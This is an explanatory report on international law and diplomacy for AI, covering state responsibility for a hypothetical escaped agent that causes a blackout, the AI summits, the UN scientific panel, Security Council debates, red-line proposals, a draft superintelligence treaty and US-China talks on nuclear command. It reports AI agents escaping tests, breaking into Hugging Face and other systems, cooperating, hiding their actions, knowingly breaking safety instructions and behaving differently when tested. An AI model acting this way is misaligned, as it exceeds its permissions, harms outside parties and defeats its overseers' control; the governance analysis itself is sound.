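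The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, reported on a trial of a scientific advisory body for the convention, which used AI as its test topic. Participants discussed the effects of AI on biosecurity but did not try to write recommendations. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. Neither the trial nor the speech committed the convention's parties to anything.

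### An AI agent that no state instructed

Suppose a company in state A is testing AI agents on a hacking exercise. One agent escapes, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and searches for more computing power. It gets into the control system of an electricity company in state B and changes a setting, cutting power to two million people for nine hours. State A's government did not know about the test.

#### Attribution

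The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, State A is responsible only if it broke an international obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and armed forces, for that of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. The agent is not a legal person, so lawyers would look to the company, which acted on its own. B therefore has no claim against A for the blackout itself. B also cannot lawfully take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal but that a state may take to make a wrongdoer comply.

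If A's army had run the test, attribution would be much easier. A state is responsible for its forces even when they exceed their orders, and it could hardly escape responsibility because its software had exceeded its instructions. But B would still have to show that A broke a rule. The cyber norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs applies only to coercion, which an accident does not involve. B might do better to argue that A violated B's sovereignty, although states disagree about what counts as a violation in cyberspace.

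#### Due diligence

State B has a better case against state A if A failed to stop the agent, because states have a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from their territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. Nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines, but the court found that it must have known about them and had given no warning.

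In the blackout, B's engineers might take three hours to trace the intrusion to a data centre in A. They could then alert A through a directory of national contact points that the UN launched in 2024 for such incidents. Once A knows about the intrusion, it is responsible if it could order the company to shut down the agent but doesn't. That does not make it responsible for what happened in the first three hours. If the agent has copied itself to a server in state C, B also has to persuade C to act.

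The corresponding cyber norm may help less. It covers only "internationally wrongful acts" that a state knowingly allows on its territory, and an accident at a private company may not count as one, because normally only a state can commit one. The norm is also voluntary. The United Nations records that states in the working group listed due diligence as a topic for further discussion, so they had not settled how far due diligence binds them online.

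B could also argue that A should have regulated such tests in advance, since a state may have to guard against serious harm that it can foresee. Before the Hugging Face break-in, A might have replied that nobody expected agents to escape from a test, but that reply is much less convincing now.

#### Whether this is enough

Existing law determines who is responsible, but it may leave B's citizens to bear the loss. Its defenders can reply that governments are not responsible for the conduct of every private company, and that B's electricity company can sue the developer.

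In 1967 states accepted international responsibility for the space activities of their private companies. In 1972 they agreed that a state that launches an object must pay for the damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. The Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris there. States have written special rules when a new technology made cross-border accidents likely, and they could do the same for AI agents.

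More modestly, Chesterman proposes minimum transparency rules so that people can trace an AI system's actions to a person, a company or a state. Without such rules, B might never find the data centre, though the rules would not settle who pays for the blackout.

### The human rights argument

Campaigners also appeal to existing law, but to argue for more restraint. Human rights law binds states throughout an AI system's life, in peace and in war, according to Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Most humanitarian law applies only during armed conflict, but armies build and test their systems in peacetime. An army might train target-recognition software on a neighbouring country's phone records years before any war. Privacy International wants states to show that such systems are lawful, necessary and proportionate,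 and to accept independent oversight.

It also calls for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until states agree on rules and effective safeguards. So although it holds that existing law already binds armies, it does not rely on that law alone to protect people.

Russia replies that human rights concerns cannot be the only basis for restricting a weapon, and that states should address them by applying existing law in good faith. But existing law includes human rights treaties, and Russia is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so relying on existing law means applying that treaty too.

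A better reply is that humanitarian law takes priority in battle. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the right to life still applies in war, but that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary. Human rights law may therefore add little for a strike on a rocket launcher, but it could add much more for surveillance, detention or a machine that guards a border in peacetime.

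States also disagree about whom these rights protect. The United States and Israel have long maintained that the treaty on civil and political rights does not bind them outside their territory. The International Court of Justice rejected that position in a 2004 opinion on Israel's conduct in occupied Palestinian territory. If the American and Israeli view is right, the treaty restricts how an army collects phone records at home but not across the border, where its targets are more likely to be.

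## The case for treating advanced civilian AI as a security risk

The hypothetical blackout began with a company's test, so neither a treaty on autonomous weapons nor a voluntary code for armed forces would have prevented it. Many researchers and some governments expect the gravest dangers from AI to start in a similar way, with civilian work on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. They fear that such a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, let criminals attack computers on a scale that once required a large staff, or escape its developers' control.

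Rules for armed forces, such as those on training officers and legally reviewing weapons, do not cover a group that asks a commercial chatbot how to grow a pathogen. Nor do they cover an AI agent that escapes during testing, before any military has bought it. Supporters of this view therefore want states to treat the development of such models as a matter of international security, whoever the customer is.

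### The evidence on the three dangers

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The second edition appeared in February 2026.

It reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody had shown that a novice could succeed, and making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill.

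The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer. Criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own code, and the report did not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more.

The report described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no easy way to regain it. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving. It also noted that models increasingly behaved as if they could tell a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

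Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a broader definition, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The agents came close to meeting that definition for several days, but they did not meet the stricter one because people stopped them.

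### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intentional or accidental. Governments agreed to study the risks together but left each country to choose its own policies. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

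South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI developers made the most concrete promises of the series there. They agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Ministers also agreed to work on thresholds, and gave as an example a model that helps someone with chemical or biological weapons. But each company sets its own threshold, so it can easily keep its promise by setting a lax one.

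| Summit | Main subject of the texts | States that signed | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Shared study of severe risks | 28 and the EU | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Thresholds for severe risks | 27 and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, growth, work and sustainability, with safety as one theme | 62, the African Union and the EU | United States, Britain |
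| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills and benefits, with trusted AI as one theme | Nearly 90, counting international organisations | None among the leading AI powers |

France and India renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit. Bruun and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to look beyond the most advanced models and their catastrophic risks to practical uses and wider benefits. The declaration set six priorities. One was for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, and the others concerned digital divides, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

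People who had come to discuss severe risks were disappointed. Bengio had no slot in the official programme to present the first edition of the safety report, so he discussed it at side events. Companies also had no clear occasion to account for their Seoul promises. The Future of Life Institute and other groups urged states not to sign. Chesterman records that many attendees thought the meeting was more a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

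Others welcomed the change. They had long thought that discussing catastrophic scenarios left too little time for the energy use of large models and their poor performance outside the English-speaking world. Governments whose languages the leading models handle badly already face the second problem, and Bletchley had offered them little.

Observers attributed the American refusal in Paris to the new administration's opposition to regulation. Britain explained its own refusal by citing concerns about national security and "global governance". Bruun and colleagues report that some commentators thought Britain disapproved of the move away from safety, or wanted to stay close to Washington. Russia was absent because the organisers did not invite it.

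The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit regained the support of the United States and Britain but required little of them. It listed voluntary work on skills, access to computing, energy efficiency, science and trusted AI. Companies promised to test their models in more languages and share findings about how people use them. These promises are useful, but a company could keep them and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

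Over four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while attention to severe risks declined. This does not prove that governments had stopped worrying, since a host that wants ninety signatures has to write about matters that concern all ninety governments, and most of their countries have no company that could build a dangerous model. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

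### What became of the safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The institutes give states technical staff who can test a model instead of relying on its maker's account. The United States convened the institutes' first joint meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members of their network included Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, but not China.

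Within a few months of the Paris summit, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

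Chesterman treats the British and American changes as part of a "whiplash" away from safety. For the three dangers here, the change was smaller than the names suggest. Both institutes kept working on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which fit easily under "security". Members of the network had also run joint tests of AI agents, so they could compare methods as well as conclusions. But the institutes have no authority over companies in one another's countries. A member that finds a dangerous flaw in a foreign model can tell the developer and the other members, but it cannot require them to act.

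China's researchers cooperate through other channels. The World Internet Conference's expert report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) had co-leaders from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. It called for a safety framework centred on the UN and argued that export controls and technological blockades were leaving less room for cooperation. The Chinese government makes the same complaint, and most of the contributors came from Chinese companies and institutions. But the report also treats loss of control and other major global risks as reasons to act, so concern about these risks extends beyond the West.

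### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The summits' hosts decided which states to invite. Chesterman notes that in 2024 the UN counted only seven states that belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred that belonged to none. The General Assembly's two new bodies are meant to include the states that have been left out.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members early in 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The first two are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel writes an annual report and shorter thematic briefs, and no UN office reviews or approves its findings.

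The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven fields that ranged from the economy and human rights to security. The report described a dilemma in which it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can perform doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, complexity grows between three and eight times in a year, and would grow at least thirtyfold if the trend held for the three years that a quick treaty might take. Negotiators who wait for certainty are therefore betting that the trend will break, as trends of this kind can.

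The thematic brief on the Hugging Face break-in followed on 21 September. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's immediate explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more worrying explanation was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

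If the second explanation is right, isolating tests better might not be enough, because an agent that understands its safeguards can plan around them. The brief suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. Because the panel is restricted to non-military AI, it could not come any closer to the Security Council's area of responsibility.

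Governments, companies and campaigners are supposed to discuss the panel's work in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres launched the Dialogue in September 2025, promising that every country could take part. The United States stayed away from the launch. The Dialogue's subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, open-source models and the gap between countries with AI expertise and those without.

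The General Assembly scheduled the first full meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. The preliminary report came out only days before, which left small delegations little time to absorb it. The format also limits what a meeting can achieve, because the co-chairs summarise the discussion and states do not negotiate a text that they would have to defend at home. The second meeting is due in New York in 2027, after which the co-chairs are to look for common understandings among governments. Any outcome that states might formally agree on would therefore come at least a year after the July meeting.

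### The Security Council takes up advanced AI

The Security Council could act faster than a treaty would allow. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and the order took effect without ratification. A similar resolution could oblige governments to make their AI companies test whether their systems could help someone with such weapons, but nobody has yet put one to a vote.

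The Council's first meetings on AI were far more general. Britain convened one in July 2023 to introduce the subject, and the United States convened another in December 2024. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third in September 2025, with Guterres, Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi as the expected speakers, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reports Guterres's warning that AI without guardrails could fuel conflict and disinformation. So many states wanted to speak that the debate ran into a third day. One of its stated aims, according to the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025), was to consider what role the Council might have. Two years after its first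 meeting on AI, the Council was still considering that question and was some way from imposing obligations on states.

France convened a fourth meeting on 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise and therefore falls within the Security Council's remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

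Four people briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face the agents had targeted in July. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they wanted.

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
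- Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn one another.
- Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify commitments.
- Delangue asked for stronger standards on disclosure, including a duty to share the full record of what an agent did.

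All four wanted some form of incident reporting, the least demanding item on the list, since a company can report an accident without slowing its research. Amodei's ban would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, but his common tests would be new. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. His own company's agents had escaped two months earlier, so he was either admitting a failure or giving a reason for someone other than the companies to judge the evidence. He seemed to accept the second point, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

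The permanent members agreed on little. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand and control them. Britain wanted governments to make companies more transparent and to prepare for accidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Xinhua reported that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to take place between governments and by consensus. Since the United States and Russia can each veto a resolution, a binding rule based on Barrot's principle had no prospect of adoption that autumn.

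The Council has since spent more time on the subject. A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and six days later Council members discussed AI and drones in war. Guterres told them that they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technology from destabilising peace. The informal group cannot make binding decisions, but it could give members the technical knowledge to draft narrower measures than a general debate allows.

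### The call for red lines

Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, Bengio, and staff of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, with a working way to enforce them. Ressa and Bengio, who co-chair the UN panel, support a policy that the panel is not allowed to recommend.

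The call leaves the list of limits to governments but offers examples. Some would restrict what people may do with AI, such as putting it in charge of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or building weapons of mass destruction with its help. Others would restrict how AI systems may behave, for example by forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down immediately. The call's organisers imagine a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

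Chesterman also sees the lack of red lines as the main gap in global AI governance, especially for systems that people could not control or contain. Maas, whose book he reviews, thinks bans on particular AI techniques work poorly because those techniques also have harmless uses. Red lines have a better record, but they require a precise definition of the harm. Maas thinks the limit on AI in nuclear command is gaining support.

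The rule against self-copying shows the difficulty. Suppose a developer tells an agent to try to copy itself to an outside server, and it succeeds in three trials out of a thousand. A strict reading would forbid the model because it can copy itself, while a lenient one would allow it because it has never done so unasked. A better test might raise the success rate to thirty in a thousand with the same model. Negotiators would need to agree on the instructions, the number of trials and the rate of successful copying they will tolerate, then revise all three as models improve. A ban on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons requires none of these decisions, because it governs a procedure that people design.

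Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not begun to negotiate such a treaty. The call did help establish "red lines" as a term. Amodei's "narrow agreements" amount to red lines, and he was addressing the governments that would have to set them.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want AI development to stop well before it reaches a red line. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of AI takeover. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think nobody knows how to make it safe. Their agreement would halt progress towards it until that problem is solved, possibly for decades.

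#### Parties

The United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Other countries would join the wider coalition in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They therefore want every country covered, but they limit decision-making to a few countries so that the two leaders can change the rules quickly.

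#### Limits

The main limit applies to training, when a developer creates a model by running calculations on vast amounts of data. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could still use existing models, but nobody could lawfully train some of them again from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the limit.

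A second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in practice, so sixteen would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴, which makes secret training on that scale unattractive. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so a small laboratory could break the approval rule without attracting attention, though it would still be far below the level that worries the drafters most.

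Engineers also keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of calculations, so a ceiling that is safe this year may not be safe in five years. For this reason, the agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. This is its most intrusive part, because inspectors can count chips but would have to interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers to police research. The restricted research might also have civilian uses, since a paper on more efficient training might help a hospital as much as a secret project.

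#### Stages and enforcement

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they propose introducing it in stages. For the chips, the coalition would first locate existing ones and track new ones as factories make them, then monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors would begin with continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits and allow a wider range of uses.

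The coalition would first impose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against states that stay outside it, followed by sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, it would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence. If "disrupt" covers sabotage or an armed attack on a data centre, an agreement meant to prevent one catastrophe could start a war, possibly with a state that never consented to the rules.

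The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would also give up benefits from better AI, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections, hurt industry and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. The 10 percent figure comes from expert opinion, which is divided. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, while most put it lower. But a government that took even a 1 percent chance seriously would have reason to do far more than the summits have done.

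They also concede that the political will does not exist, and Kratsios's remarks to the Council support this. In November 2025, they thought the plan would work "if implemented today", but models have become much more capable since then, so the same ceiling would now permit more capable models.

### Whether the risks are speculative

Critics object that this approach would have governments regulate on the basis of a forecast. Delangue told the Council that fear-based narratives and images from science fiction should not drive decisions about AI. He was more concerned about unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source tools to correct this. His company, Hugging Face, depends on open models, so he has an interest in that remedy. But he was also the only one of the four speakers whose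 company had been a victim, so it is hard to dismiss his view as inexperience with the danger.

Another criticism, made in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), is that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio argues that policies relying on the definition will repeat the omission. He prefers the account on page 38 of the panel's own preliminary report, which names decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of harm. The same criticism applies to saying of the July incident that "the agents escaped", which is true but leaves out that OpenAI had chosen the task, the training and the isolation that failed.

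Some figures support the objection that distant dangers crowd out present ones. The World Internet Conference report counts about 400 AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60 percent involved issues such as digital security, privacy, human rights and transparency. The data come from a monitor that tracks news coverage, so part of the rise must reflect greater interest in AI. Even so, the data describe harm to people now, while no one has yet released a pathogen that an AI helped design.

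Supporters responded by pointing to incidents from 2026, which Stanciuc (2026) lists in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI's agents were involved in an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May. In July they carried out about 17,600 actions in five days against Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models had reached real systems belonging to outsiders during tests. Bengio acknowledged a common suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also said that "the race is not a law of nature," rejecting the companies' excuse that competition forces them to keep going.

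These incidents show that part of the case is no longer speculative. Agents from two leading companies got into systems they had no permission to enter, and OpenAI's agents cooperated to do so. The claim that this could lead to human extinction is still an argument about future systems, and the incidents give no evidence either way on biological weapons. They also support Salvaggio's argument, since ordinary precautions by the companies might have prevented much of the damage.

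The summits suggest that economic concerns have mostly crowded out security concerns, rather than the reverse. Paris and New Delhi gave the larger share of their texts to access, jobs and growth, and companies did not have to account publicly for the promises they had made in Seoul. Some measures would serve both sets of concerns. A duty to report incidents and hand over the agents' records would have helped Hugging Face's engineers in July, and it would give the UN panel better evidence about more capable systems.

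## The case for direct agreements between major powers

The companies that train the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese, and Russia and the United States hold almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. Supporters of direct agreements conclude that the limits these few states agree to among themselves matter most.

Two governments can also settle matters that a large conference cannot. They have two sets of objections to reconcile, compared with up to 128 in the Weapons Convention, and they can talk privately about systems that neither would describe in front of other delegations. The United States and the Soviet Union reached several such agreements without needing any third country's approval. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained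 incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and in 1988 they promised to give at least a day's notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Supporters of direct agreements usually start with nuclear weapons, because few states have them and a mistake with them could be worse than any other military error. AI could enter nuclear command at four points.

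| Point of entry | What AI might do | How it could cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Sort satellite and radar signals into missiles and everything else | It mistakes an unfamiliar rocket for an attack |
| Intelligence analysis | Search images and intercepted messages for signs that a rival is preparing to strike | It takes an exercise for preparation, or an enemy feeds it false data |
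| Communications | Route orders, filter out forgeries and repair broken links | It blocks a genuine order to stand down |
| Launch advice | Compare possible responses and recommend one | A leader with a few minutes to decide accepts advice that rests on an earlier error |

Warning systems made such errors long before modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles and reported five launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

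Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. If software classifies 1,000 radar tracks a year and wrongly reports an attack once in every 10,000, it will raise a false alarm about once in ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, false alarms will outnumber real ones by about a hundred to one.

Armed forces reduce the danger of false alarms by checking each warning with a different kind of sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radar each err independently once in 10,000 tracks. Both will then be wrong about the same track only once in 100 million tracks, which at 1,000 tracks a year is one false alarm in 100,000 years. Using a single AI model to interpret both feeds calls for caution because the errors may no longer be independent, and the rate could move back towards one false alarm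 a decade.

An enemy could also cause the error on purpose. Klare reports warnings from experts, including former military officials, that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch. But faster analysis could also give a leader more time to think.

### The Biden–Xi statement of 2024

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 dialogue, called it the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

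The statement covers the decision to launch but not the software that informs it. If a classifier mistook a research rocket for a missile and a president ordered a strike in response, the decision would still have been under human control. The leaders also did not say how much time or independent evidence the person deciding should have.

Even so, the episode supports the case for direct agreements. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which contained a similar commitment on nuclear weapons. China may have disliked much else in the Blueprint, whereas Biden and Xi had to agree on only one sentence.

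The talks around the statement began in Geneva in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI. A National Security Council director and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Asia Society, both the Geneva channel and the envoy's post ended with the change of administration in Washington.

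### Why nuclear powers opposed the UN resolution

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to set a wider rule, voting 118 to 9 to demand that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Klare adds that the resolution encourages states to study the dangers together and calls on nuclear-armed states to act immediately.

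Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it. The British, French and American votes look odd because in 2022 the three countries jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use.

The UN's account of the vote gives no reasons for it, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One possible reason is scope, since the resolution covers whole systems, down to the software that routes a message, while the Lima statement covers only a decision. A government might fear that the resolution's wording would rule out automation it already relies on, though that fear seems exaggerated because "oversight" could mean a technician watching the network. The 2022 promise was also broad, since it covered actions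 that inform a decision, which include early warning.

The forum may have mattered more, at least for Washington and Moscow. The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted by Klare), and it could have made the same objection to this one. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. But Britain and France did not oppose the companion resolution, so they must have objected to something in the nuclear text. They may have disliked its link between human control and the elimination of nuclear weapons, or the idea of states without such weapons telling them how to manage their own.

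Whatever the reasons, the vote helps the case for direct agreements. The Assembly's majority has little influence over the arsenals in question, and six of the states that own them refused to accept its wording. The refusal was also a setback for supporters of human control, because three governments that had made that promise themselves passed up a chance to have more than a hundred others endorse a similar one.

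### The September 2026 texts

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the Beijing meeting in May, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in September, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

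The American and Chinese governments published almost identical passages on AI even though their leaders had sounded far apart in public. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that its development should always remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Within two days, the White House had published its passage in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two together.

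| Line | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
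| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are small, but the name for the technology could cause trouble. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to this term, but the Chinese passage uses only "AI". Researchers use "super intelligence" more narrowly, and if an official read "SI incidents" in that narrower sense, the break-in at Hugging Face would not count as one.

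Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, also said that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither passage on AI includes this commitment. The ministry's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two armed forces will conclude "as soon as possible". If a military drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, officers would probably need that memorandum more than the AI channel.

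#### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, presumably the talks before the September summit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes those talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but the 2024 Geneva talks fit that description better.

The evidence for a November round is weaker. Shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said they were still setting up the channel. Neither government appears to have announced a November round by early December. So American and Chinese officials have discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue has met since it was named, or whether anyone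 can use the channel yet.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have published an agreed text on AI from that meeting, and the reports of an understanding come from American interviews.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, much as he had said in Washington. Xinhua does not mention guardrails or military decisions, and it presents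 the remark as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the leaders.

Bessent went further on CNBC the next day, but he described the agreement in three ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

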